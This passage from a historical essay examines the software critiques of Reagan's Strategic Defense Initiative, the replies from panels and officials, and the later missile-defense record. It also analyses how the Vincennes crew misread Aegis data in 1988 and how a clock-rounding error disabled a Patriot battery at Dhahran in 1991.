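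When an expert system failed, programmers added rules, as in the earlier example of the ship with sick sonar operators. Parnas thought this produced programs that nobody understood: "One never knows when the program will fail." He complained that discussions of expert systems in practical use always cited the same one, which chose components for VAX computers, and he had read that it had become a maintenance nightmare. He was exaggerating a little, since a few expert systems were already on sale, though most were still prototypes.

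Parnas's account of demonstrations would fit much of Strategic Computing. When he examined heuristic programs closely, he found that they handled a few obvious cases. Their developers demonstrated those cases, often spectacularly, and described the others as extensions for future researchers, which never appeared. Parnas later gave an example from 1967, when he sat on the committee for a doctoral thesis about a program that answered questions on drawings. The program did well when the student demonstrated it, but Parnas made it fail repeatedly when he tried it himself. The supervisor, Herbert Simon, answered that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users". One old story chosen by a critic proves little about a whole field, but the Soviet Union would certainly have tried to make a missile defense fail.

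SDI also lacked experts to interview. A fleet scheduler can explain, up to a point, how to choose a replacement ship, but Parnas asked whether anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys by looking at objects in ballistic flight.

In lecture slides, Parnas (2018) did allow heuristics where the result stays correct even if the heuristic's choice is poor. A program may use a rule of thumb to decide which replacement ship to list first, if something else ensures that every ship on the list can do the job, but not to decide whether an object is a warhead. By this standard, much decision support is acceptable, but only if the officer or another program actually checks the list.

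Parnas's complaint about interviews does not apply to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that experts recite. Given thousands of labeled pictures, a network can learn to tell an 8 from a B without anyone explaining the difference. In 2017 Parnas still wrote that neural networks could do nothing that conventional programs could not, and that character recognition was unsolved. Both judgments are now out of date. Learned systems, which are AI-1 without AI-2, have done far better than he expected.

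The lack of human experts also matters less. Engineers who launch test missiles know which objects are warheads, so they can label the sensor data and train a network on it even if no person could tell the objects apart. But they cannot get examples of decoys that an enemy has kept secret.

Parnas's warning about unpredictable failure still applies. He wrote that programs that learn may err because their experience is incomplete or biased, and may fail in unusual situations. The problem is in one respect more serious now, because a neural network has no written rules to check for gaps. Engineers could prove that the software runs the network correctly, but not that the network identifies warheads correctly, because nobody has a formal definition of what a warhead looks like to a sensor.

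Learned systems suit statistical testing. If a neural network makes no errors on 3,000 labeled cases it has not seen before, testers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on cases of that kind is below one in 1,000. This result does not cover other kinds of cases, which an enemy will try to produce.

Parnas also warned in 2017 that people come to rely on an AI program that hardly ever fails, and may then overlook a failure or be unable to carry on without the program. This danger is close to automation bias.

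### Who was paid to be optimistic

Several people told Parnas that they knew the software could not work but wanted SDI to continue because it might pay for good research. In his last essay, he replied by asking whether it was honest for them to take the public's money based on a hope they did not share, and argued that the research would be poor value anyway.

According to Parnas, most of the people who chose military research projects had neither done successful research nor built large systems. They had no time to study the stacks of detailed proposals they received, so they asked people they knew for advice. Contractors took approaches they thought unwise because the customer had asked for them, while the customer assumed that the contractors believed in those approaches. He said all the members of his own panel stood to profit if SDI continued and that none had built battle management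 software.

In the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), Parnas said that scientists who privately doubted SDI would tell him "but it is good for my laboratory". Many first-rate people wrote one proposal after another and never got to work on the contracts they won.

This is one man's testimony, without figures. Parnas also had a stake in the subject, because the Pentagon had been slow to adopt the methods he developed as a researcher. His Navy project, meant to show how to write better software, was supposed to take two to four years from 1977 but was still unfinished in 1985. He expected to lose all his military contracts after he spoke out, and was surprised to keep them.

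But Horning, who was not on the panel and had no quarrel with it, heard something that supports the charge. In the report that Neumann circulated, Horning said the members were neither crazy nor foolish, and that they accepted that existing methods could not produce the software in the Fletcher plan, even with help from AI and program proofs. One member, Richard Lipton, wondered why software researchers showed so little imagination. Lipton said that for a few billion dollars, physicists would promise to improve a laser's output by nine orders of magnitude, while computer scientists wouldn't promise even one or two for software production. Horning thought that progress depended mainly on the supply of very good researchers, and that a sudden flood of money would slow it by turning them into administrators.

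Lipton treated a careful estimate as a lack of ambition, as DARPA's manager had done when setting the schedule for the robot vehicle. The same kind of funding paid for real advances in speech recognition, but the incentive made promises a poor guide to which projects would succeed. Offutt told Mohr that SDI was a research program and that the panel's job was to find methods that did not yet exist.

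## The replies to Parnas and the later record of missile defense

The panel that Parnas had quit, the Eastport Study Group, published its conclusions in December 1985 in *Summer Study 1985*. Its chairman was Danny Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California. The members thought programmers could write the software for a missile defense with technology that would exist within several years. But they advised the SDI Organization not to count on the new programming methods that Offutt hoped they would find. They wanted a defense designed so that simpler software could run it.

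### A defense designed around its software

Armed forces usually bought weapons first and then added the computers and communications to control them. The Fletcher panel had called this the "applique approach" and warned against it for SDI. Contractors who presented early designs to Cohen's panel had still started from the sensors and weapons, and had assumed that battle management would account for less than 5% of the cost.

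The contractors had also copied an example from the Fletcher study in which every sensor and weapon had complete information about the battle. With a shared list of every missile, warhead and decoy, the defense could avoid shooting twice at the same target. But the software would have to keep that list consistent across a fleet of satellites during a nuclear war, and the panel didn't believe anyone could write it or test it adequately. Weapons cost so much more than software that designers would always be tempted to save a few shots by writing cleverer programs. The panel wanted them to buy extra weapons instead and keep the programs simple, because "excessively complex software can not be produced at any cost".

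Its own design resembled a military chain of command. A few satellites within several hundred kilometers of each other would form a battle group. They would combine their measurements perhaps every hundredth of a second, choose targets among the missiles below and send a summary to a higher level, which might update its picture once a second. The higher level could be slower because signals travel much faster than missiles, and a satellite does not immediately need information about targets beyond its reach. Commanders would still have to authorize firing and could arm some groups and not others.

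In the panel's preliminary simulations, satellites that chose their own targets while the missiles' engines were burning needed about 20% more shots than a perfectly coordinated system. The panel considered the extra shots a small sacrifice for software that people could test.

Its argument about testing relied on a comparison with nuclear missiles. Nobody had ever launched the whole American force, but a fault in one missile does not generally cause a fault in another. If one type of missile hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners could therefore expect about 80% of those missiles to do so in a war. If battle groups were equally independent, engineers could test one group at a time and predict how the whole defense would perform.

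That argument depends on the battle groups failing independently. Suppose a defense has 100 groups and each has a 10% chance of failing in an attack. If they fail independently, about 10 will fail, and the chance of losing 90 or more is practically zero. Now suppose that all 100 share a flaw, and that one attack in ten triggers it. Each group still has a 10% chance of failing, but now there is a 10% chance that they all fail at once. Engineers who tested single groups against a representative sample of attacks would see a 90% success rate in both cases.

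The panel's remedy was to have different companies build the groups with different software, so that the groups would be unlikely to share the same mistakes. It also wanted research on whether separate programmers tend to make the same errors. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified antimissile problem from the same specification. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Using separate companies also cannot protect against a decoy that is unknown to all of them.

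Some coordination was unavoidable. While the warheads coasted through space, the system was supposed to predict where they would land and keep too many from reaching any one area. This required information from across the battle, and the panel admitted that engineers would have to rely on simulation to test this coordination. The panel left open how far planners should consider attacks on the defense itself, because it thought the question was beyond its expertise. An enemy who blinded or destroyed many groups at once would make them fail together even if their software had nothing in common.

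### Where the panel agreed with Parnas

The Eastport Study Group thanked Parnas in the introduction to its report and accepted much of what he had said. Its members wrote that software of this size would contain errors, that it could not be tested at full scale short of a war, and that they expected no breakthrough that would let anyone write 10 million lines without mistakes. They did not expect artificial intelligence, program proofs or automatic programming to be enough by themselves. They also complained that many of the Pentagon's biggest software contractors were decades behind the state of the art.

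They differed from Parnas mainly in concluding that, if errors were inevitable, designers should try to limit the harm each one could do. One suggestion was to attach a margin of error to important numbers. A commander who saw a report of 600 missiles, give or take 400, would know that the sensors disagreed, whereas 600 give or take 4 would mean that several independent sources had found nearly the same number. NORAD's crews had made this kind of comparison themselves in June 1980, when the screens showed hundreds of missiles and the sensors showed none.

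The panel also set a lower goal. A system deployed in the 1990s would have to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, but the panel did not expect it to be nearly perfect. A better system might follow between 2000 and 2010. The lower goal avoids Parnas's first premise, that the defense had to make nuclear weapons obsolete, but gives up what Reagan had promised the public.

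### The debates at MIT and Stanford

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) brought the two sides together at MIT in the fall of 1985. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason*, argued that the software was not feasible. Cohen and Charles Seitz, a fellow panel member who designed parallel computers, argued that it was.

Parnas and Seitz were partly arguing about different systems. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, an account of the debate for university teachers, points out that Parnas started from Reagan's call to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Seitz started from a milder sentence in the same speech that announced a long-term research program to begin to eliminate the threat. Seitz argued that engineers understood hierarchies well, that a hierarchy suited the way the satellites would be spread out, and that it would divide the software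 into manageable modules.

Bowyer summarizes the exchange as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". This is a fair criticism of Seitz's speech but not of the panel's report, which discussed testing at length. The defenders also had a partial answer to the lack of time for repairs. If an error disabled only one battle group, the others could carry on without a programmer.

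Those who replied to Parnas had much less to say about the missing specification. Bowyer's *Video Review*, a shorter summary of the recording, attributes this point to both Parnas and Weizenbaum. The panel recommended an "open system" whose parts engineers could replace quickly when they learned of a new countermeasure. That would help if they learned of it in peacetime, but if they first saw it during an attack, they would have half an hour at most to replace the parts.

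Cohen suggested that the software's size might become an asset. This could be true of a defense made of many independent satellites, because losing a few would matter less. Cohen also cited the space shuttle as an example of large, complex software that worked. Parnas answered that NASA can delay a launch until the last second, but a president cannot telephone Moscow to delay a nuclear war.

A second debate took place at Stanford on December 19. Dave Caulkins, a member of CPSR, described it in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985) and warned that the account might be biased. Richard Lipton, from Cohen's panel, said that the system in the Fletcher study could not work and agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms of it. Lipton proposed a system with no central battle management. Each satellite would have its own sensors, weapons and computers, would treat messages from the others only as advice,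 and might even run software written by the KGB. Lipton compared this to the American banking system, which worked reasonably well although nobody had ever tested it as a whole.

Parnas replied that the satellites would still form one system, whatever Lipton called it, and would need to share all the information they could because the problem was so hard. He described a fraudulent $38,000 check that carried one bank's name and another bank's magnetic code. The two banks' machines sent it back and forth until the thief had escaped with the money. Lipton answered that the banking system had not collapsed. Both were right, but the goal mattered because a single warhead that gets through a missile defense may destroy a city, a far worse loss than the $38,000 a bank can write off.

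Parnas also questioned the arithmetic of layered defense. The Soviet Union had about 9,000 strategic warheads. If three layers each independently stop 80% of the warheads that reach them, 0.8% get through, or 72 warheads. But if a disguise that gets warheads past the first layer also gets them past the other two, 20% get through, or 1,800. Nobody had shown that the layers would be independent, and Parnas thought they probably would not be.

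### The assessment for Congress

Congress asked its scientific advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whether anyone could meet SDI's software requirements. OTA put Parnas and Seitz on its advisory panel, though it took sole responsibility for the conclusions. In *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), it found "a significant probability" that the defense would suffer a catastrophic failure the first, and presumably only, time it was used in a real war.

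OTA defined a catastrophic failure as a fall to 10% or less of expected performance, so a system designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would have failed catastrophically if it destroyed 1,000 or fewer. It admitted that this limit was arbitrary. It did not quantify the probability of such a failure and said only that it was large enough to take seriously. This was consistent with its finding that there was no good way to measure how dependable such software would be. The conclusion is therefore a judgment based on experience with other systems, and its value depends on how well OTA compared those systems with missile defense.

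OTA listed features that had helped people build large systems they could depend on, and checked SDI against two systems that its supporters often mentioned:

| Helpful feature | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and heavy use, including misuse | Yes | No | No |
| Surroundings that designers can predict | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that do little harm | Yes | No | No |
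| Requirements that seldom change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier systems that engineers understand well | Yes | Yes | No |
| An orderly development process | Yes | Yes | Not yet known |

SDI's supporters often cited the telephone network as an example. Solomon Buchsbaum, a senior executive at AT&T Bell Laboratories, told the Senate that comparable systems on the ground, above all the public telephone network, had already demonstrated most if not all of what SDI's battle management needed. Engineers who designed and maintained the company's switching equipment disagreed in a letter to Congress. They wrote that new equipment rarely worked reliably when they first connected it, despite rigorous tests, and that new software had about one error per thousand lines when it was delivered. They could route calls around a broken switching center while they repaired it. The engineers had more direct experience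 of such failures than Buchsbaum, and their evidence suggests that the network became dependable through regular use, which SDI could not have.

The Soviet Union would also partly control how often the software changed. Each new Soviet decoy or missile could force the Americans to modify their programs, and modifications introduce errors. OTA thought the software might never pass even its peacetime tests, because repairs after one test could cause failures in the next.

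OTA took the Eastport Study Group's design seriously but had doubts about its benefits. If battle groups shared less information, each would have to follow more objects and identify more decoys, so simplifying the connections could complicate the parts. Even a small exchange of data needed communication software almost as difficult as a large one. OTA also noted that nobody had released the analysis behind the figure of 20% more shots, so outsiders could not check the main drawback of the panel's proposal.

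Secrecy kept some of the criticism from the public too. OTA delivered a classified version of its report in August 1987, then spent months negotiating with the Pentagon over what it could publish. The public version appeared in May 1988 without the last three chapters, which covered countermeasures and attacks on the defense, the subjects on which Parnas's argument about specifications depended most. Secrecy had also played a part in the defense of Safeguard in 1969, when an official cited advice that the public could not see.

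### Replies from the program and its supporters

SDI officials told OTA that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They pointed out that the armed forces had deployed other systems, such as the Minuteman nuclear missile and the Navy's Aegis ship-defense system, without testing them completely.

Minuteman supports the case made by Parnas's critics only if the defense consists of independent parts, which they had to prove. The Air Force could fire single missiles on a test range and learn something about all the others. Aegis is a closer comparison because its software has to track many targets and assign weapons to them. But a ship's crew can practice against real aircraft and target drones, and the Navy can correct faults between exercises.

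The conservative Heritage Foundation published a longer rebuttal, *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), by the consultant Robert Jarrell. Jarrell accused the critics of assuming a single central computer and ignoring decentralized designs. His preferred example was Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small satellites that would find missiles with their own sensors and destroy them by colliding with them. Jarrell cited private estimates that each satellite would need only 100,000 to 200,000 lines of code, and the whole system about 700,000.

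Those estimates are a good reply to critics who objected to 100 million lines of code, but not to Parnas, whose argument also applied to small and decentralized programs. Thousands of identical satellites running the same program would also share all its flaws.

Jarrell thought that simulation could replace a real attack as a test, since a computer cannot tell simulated data from real. This is true, but the people who write the simulation still have to guess what the enemy will do. As evidence that complex software could work immediately, Jarrell described an SDI experiment of September 1986 called Delta 180, in which one spacecraft tracked a rocket and destroyed it by collision. Programmers had written about a million lines for it in six months, and the software worked perfectly the first time. But one success rules out only failure rates above 95%, as the earlier table of trials shows,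 and the experimenters had arranged the target themselves.

Jarrell was right that some newspapers had exaggerated OTA's finding, since OTA had not said that the defense would probably fail. But Jarrell also claimed that OTA had used "significant" as a professional statistician would, when OTA had explained that it meant large enough to take seriously.

Jarrell's best argument was that critics applied a double standard, since the United States relied on its nuclear missiles without ever having fired them all to see whether they worked. But a partial failure would matter much less for the missiles than for a defense. The United States had about 11,000 strategic warheads, so if 20% of them failed, 8,800 would still arrive, more than enough to deter an attack. A defense that missed 20% of 9,000 Soviet warheads would let through 1,800, which could easily destroy the country. A higher standard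 for the defense is therefore reasonable given Reagan's goal. Jarrell's objection is much stronger if the goal is only to make an attacker less confident, because even a system that its owners do not fully trust might deter an attacker.

The two sides were closer than their rhetoric suggested on the fear that the system would open fire without human approval. Jarrell wrote that a human commander would have to authorize it to fire. Parnas said at Stanford that a person would probably have enough time to make that overall decision, although software would have to manage the battle that followed.

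### Why computing experts sounded less certain than physicists

Physicists also argued about SDI, but they reached a common position more easily than computing experts did. In *Speaking as scientists*, the historian Rebecca Slayton compares the two professions. Physicists described missile defense in terms of simple systems governed by natural laws, which gave them some consensus. Computing experts described complex systems and how people produce them, and they remained divided between theory and practice. Both groups were speaking to politicians who expected certainty from scientists.

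The Eastport Study Group had noticed the same difference. Its members pointed out that nobody proposed to power laser weapons with perpetual-motion machines, because everyone knew that the laws of physics made them impossible. Nobody had a comparable law for predicting whether a large software project would succeed. A physicist could plan experiments to find out whether a certain laser would work as a weapon, but a researcher comparing two ways of writing a huge program would have to pay for many such programs, and the result might still depend on who wrote them. Experts could not back their warnings with "hard figures", so a manager who wanted to save money on hardware could easily overrule them.

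No theoretical law ruled out success, and McCarthy had used this against the critics in *Computing for SDI*, but no law guaranteed success either. Parnas relied on long experience of how software fails, which is evidence, but outsiders are more likely to mistake it for opinion than they would an equation.

Parnas, Cohen, Seitz and Lipton agreed that the software would contain errors and that nobody could test the whole defense realistically. They disagreed about how much confidence tests of the parts could justify, and how much confidence the country needed. The public debates made this division look deeper than it was. The national press covered the MIT event, as Jacky recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, and a reader could easily have concluded that the experts were evenly split on whether the software was possible.

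### What the critique changed

The SDI Organization accepted the panel's main conclusion. When it released the report in early 1986, it agreed that battle management might be the "long pole in the tent", the part most likely to delay everything else. Major Simon Worden, science adviser to the organization's director, had already said at Stanford that battle management would be feasible if the elements of the defense were independent. Brilliant Pebbles took that independence close to its limit.

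The program's stated aims also became more modest. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) kept a thoroughly effective defense as the long-term objective. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff set a minimum level of performance for the first phase, and one of that phase's missions was to deny Soviet planners confidence that an attack would succeed. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) estimated that such a first phase might destroy from a few to a modest fraction of the attacking warheads.

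In 1988 the organization set up a National Test Bed for simulating battles. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 thesis by Adams, an Air Force captain, reports that the experts agreed on few things, among them a national test bed and the need to settle the design of battle management before developing the software.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Parnas. Before he joined the debate, the Fletcher panel had already warned against adding the software last, and Cohen's panel might have recommended loose coordination without him. But his resignation made it much harder for officials to treat software as a minor item.

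The critique had less effect on spending. By June 1987 the organization had committed $275.9 million to battle management. OTA calculated that about $78 million of this was for simulations and the technology to run them. Another $3.1 million was for making hardware and software tolerate faults and $2.5 million was for new software engineering techniques, together about 2% of the total. This spending did not fit the advice of the panel, which had called fault tolerance the central question. Officials also still planned to ask for a decision on development in the early 1990s, when they expected to understand the later phases only partially.

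### From Star Wars to 44 interceptors

The United States never built SDI. After the Soviet Union collapsed, planners turned to a much smaller threat, an attack with a handful of warheads by a country such as North Korea or an accidental launch by Russia or China. Bowyer found that students who accepted Parnas's argument against the original plan often thought defending against this smaller threat might be possible. Bowyer explains that engineers can build in a large margin of safety when there are few targets. They can fire several interceptors at each one and accept that some will miss.

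Firing extra interceptors at a warhead helps only against failures that the interceptors do not share. If each has a 60% chance of hitting and they fail independently, four have a 97% chance of destroying the warhead (1 − 0.4⁴). But if the same decoy would fool all four, firing four is little better than firing one.

Early tests gave little reason for confidence even in single interceptors. An assessment that Bowyer quotes counted 20 attempts to destroy a target by direct collision, made over about 15 years in several missile defense programs. Six succeeded. None of the tests included a real attempt to evade the interceptor or hide the target, or a real battle management system to combine data from different kinds of sensors.

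Parnas's point about specifications came up again in a dispute over software for telling warheads from decoys. Nira Schwartz, a whistleblower, alleged that the contractor TRW knew its programs performed far worse than it had told the government. A review team found the programs well designed and said that they worked properly, provided that the Pentagon had the right information about the enemy's warheads and decoys. An enemy has a strong incentive to conceal or falsify that information.

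In 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the country was likely to deploy some defenses before it had finished testing them, and argued that even a system that did not work properly would make an adversary hesitate. President George W. Bush ordered the deployment in December 2002, and the first interceptors of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense went into silos in Alaska in July 2004, before a realistic operational test. That December, in the first intercept attempt after the deployment, a software check shut the interceptor down before it could leave its silo. In the next attempt, two months later, a fault in the ground equipment kept the interceptor from launching.

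From 1999 to the end of 2023, the system and its prototypes hit the target in 12 of 20 attempts, not counting one test in which the target failed. The last four attempts, between 2014 and 2023, all succeeded, which suggests improvement. One, in 2017, was the first interception of a target with the range of an intercontinental missile, and another, in 2019, used two interceptors against the same target. By then the Pentagon had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California.

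Most of the failures in missile defense tests came from hardware, such as a kill vehicle that did not separate from its rocket. None was the kind Parnas might have expected, in which a complicated battle overwhelms the software, but the tests never included such a battle. The crews faced one target at a time and knew roughly when it would come. The results are therefore good evidence of whether an interceptor can hit a warhead, but weak evidence of how the system would handle a surprise attack with unfamiliar decoys. They did not justify President Trump's statement in October 2017 that American missiles could knock out an incoming one 97% of the time. That figure is roughly the chance that at least one of four interceptors would hit if their failures were independent, and nobody has demonstrated that they are.

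### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered a defense against missiles from major powers as well as smaller states, which brought back much of the problem Reagan had set. That May, he announced that the system, now called Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion, be ready in about three years and have a success rate close to 100%. These promises are unusually precise, so the cost and date can be checked, but the success rate will be much harder to check, for the reasons Parnas gave in 1985.

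The same month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the orbiting weapons alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, depending on the design, for a system that could stop only one or two missiles from a country like North Korea. Most of the expense arises because few of the weapons are in range of a launch site at any time, a problem the Eastport Study Group had already explained. A satellite whose weapons reach 2,000 kilometers covers about 2.5% of the Earth, so if an enemy launches all its missiles from one place, only about one weapon in 40 is close enough to attack them while their engines burn. To fire one shot at each of 10 missiles launched together, the United States would need about 400 weapons in orbit, however good its software.

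Contractors have also proposed letting AI manage the battle. In 2025 Booz Allen Hamilton promoted a design called "Brilliant Swarms", in which satellites would use AI to detect missiles, work together and destroy them by collision. Modern computers make it much easier to give each satellite enough processing power, and learned software may well track objects and choose targets better than the programs of the 1980s. But if every satellite carries a copy of the same neural network, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Cohen's panel wanted different companies to write different software to avoid this. Developers could train several networks separately, but networks that learned from the same test flights might still all fail to recognize the same decoy.

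## Aegis and Patriot crews and their computers, 1988 to 2005

On July 3, 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that SDI's supporters had cited as a precedent. Aegis links a powerful radar to missiles and to computers that track many aircraft at once, and its tracking worked well that day.

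### What the *Vincennes* recorded and what its crew believed

The ship's computers recorded radar measurements and many of the crew's button presses, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare the crew's testimony with the recordings. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports the results.

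The *Vincennes* and a frigate were fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to the same airfield, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the July 4 weekend. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. The airliner sent code 6760 in a mode that civil and military aircraft share, while Iranian F-14s had been sending code 1100 in a military mode.

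| Time (GMT) | What the computers recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, code 6760 | "Unknown, assumed enemy", the standard label for flights from Iran; some hear a report of an F-14 |
| 6:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | The identification supervisor announces code 1100 and a possible F-14 |
| 6:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters that an F-14 is approaching; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
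| 6:52 | 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain holds his fire; some operators later recall a descent starting |
| 6:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, reports begin that the aircraft is descending |
| 6:54:05 | About 12 miles, above 12,000 feet, 380 knots | The captain turns the firing key; the identification supervisor later recalls 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |
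| 6:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The Aegis data were largely right, but the crew misread them. The airliner climbed the whole way, stayed in its air corridor and never sent the military code.

Fogarty had a good explanation for the military code. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the aircraft, but the equipment kept querying transponders near the airfield until someone adjusted it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried its signal to the ship. Another operator then labeled the track "F-14" on a large screen, where people could mistake one person's guess for the computer's output.

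The altitude reports are harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, although the coordinator's display would have shown it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist thought the coordinator had become convinced that an F-14 was attacking and had unconsciously made the data fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Recent experience may have encouraged this. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and only two to airliners. Fogarty also considered it possible that the coordinator had simply confused altitude with distance. Three others supported the claim of a descent, though perhaps only because they had heard the coordinator. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude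 as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another ship was using for it. A British warship's data link then attached 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. One operator on the *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. Crew members later remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link, and the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

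Captain Will Rogers did not check the aircraft's altitude because he was following the gunboats, the large screens could not show it, and he relied on the officer beside him to monitor the air. That officer passed on the reports without looking at his own display, and told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. The crew trusted one another over the machine, which is close to the opposite of automation bias.

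The tapes also show that stress badly affected the crew's work at the consoles. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar to guide the missiles. The request failed because the officer in charge of air defense had not finished authorizing it and kept pressing "engage" at a prompt to choose a weapon. A sailor had also looked for the flight in a timetable but overlooked it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the mistake partly to the dark room, the flight's late departure and a difference in time zones.

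The crew of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Two crew members took it for a commercial flight, and their captain judged it no threat. Their decision was easier because they were not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for their ship.

Correct reports might not have saved the airliner. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds to deal with an aircraft that kept approaching and did not answer warnings. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that knowing the correct altitude would have been decisive. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. I can't settle this from the tapes, but Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected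 no fighter radar, so he was still open to contrary evidence.

Crowe's first public account had repeated the crew's errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its usual corridor. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had shifted from Aegis to its operators. The radar was not at fault, but the system's design deserved some of the blame. Crowe himself wanted altitude shown on the large screens, and Fogarty wanted the transponder equipment to follow the selected aircraft automatically.

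### The Navy's experiments on stress

Fogarty and Crist also recommended research on how stress affects the crews of such ships. In 1990 the Navy began a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which lasted most of the decade. Researchers interviewed officers and put them in simulated combat with ambiguous aircraft and too little time.

George Kaempf, Gary Klein and colleagues asked Aegis officers about real incidents and found that the officers seldom compared options. Most of the time they recognized a familiar kind of situation and did what usually worked. Their main difficulty was working out what was happening, so a computer that ranked possible responses would have helped them little.

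Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained teams of officers to notice signs of stress and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. Some team leaders also gave short, regular summaries of the situation. In simulated battles, the trained teams did better than teams without this training. On the *Vincennes*, a regular summary might have given the officer who suspected an airliner another chance to say so.

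Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues tested a new display that plotted each aircraft's recent changes in altitude and listed the evidence for and against treating it as a threat. Officers who used it asked fewer clarifying questions, identified more of the important aircraft and ships early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. The experiments were small and took place in simulators. Acting sooner against real attackers is also only half of the task. The other half is leaving harmless aircraft alone, which the *Vincennes* crew had failed to do.

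### How many Scuds did Patriot destroy in 1991?

Engineers designed Patriot, the Army's mobile air defense system, to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used it against Iraq's Scud missiles. On February 15, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon's Patriot factory that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it engaged.

The 98% figure counted Scuds "intercepted", which Brigadier General Robert Drolet later told Congress meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. The Army estimated success rates of 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, then lowered them in 1992 to a little over 70% and 40%. That September, GAO reported that the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead existed for only about 9% of engagements. GAO concluded that nobody had the data to say how well Patriot had performed, so the other 91% were not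 necessarily failures.

Theodore Postol and George Lewis of MIT studied television footage and concluded that Patriots had destroyed few warheads, possibly none. The Army and Raytheon replied that television cameras were too slow to show whether an interception had succeeded. The objection was reasonable, because a Scud traveling at 3,750 miles an hour moves about 56 meters between frames at 30 frames a second. But Postol and Lewis also had footage of warheads exploding on the ground after the Patriots had passed, and that evidence does not depend on split-second timing. Many Scuds broke up as they fell, so a Patriot could hit a piece of the missile and leave the warhead intact.

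Better records could have settled more of these questions. The Army had portable data recorders, but GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that American commanders did not use them because they feared the recorders would shut the Patriot system down unexpectedly. The *Vincennes* inquiry, by contrast, had the ship's data tapes and was able to use them to correct an admiral's account within weeks.

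### A third of a second at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area did not fire. Its computer had been running for over 100 hours, and its clock calculation was off by about a third of a second.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, it multiplied by 0.1, but one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer cut the number off to fit 24 bits, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tenth of a second. In 100 hours there are:

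100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

The total error was therefore:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

After the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where it will appear next and examines only that region, called the range gate. If the object is there, the computer treats it as a Scud and tracks it. With the wrong time, the computer looked in the wrong place. GAO calculated how far the gate moved:

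| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours. (The table's distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 meters per second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the final shift would be about 575 meters, still far too much.)

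The mathematician Robert Skeel pointed out in 1992 that programmers had improved the time conversion in some parts of the software but not in others. The difference between the two versions' results grew as the clock ran. If the whole program had made the same error, most of it would have canceled out, because a prediction depends on the difference between two times.

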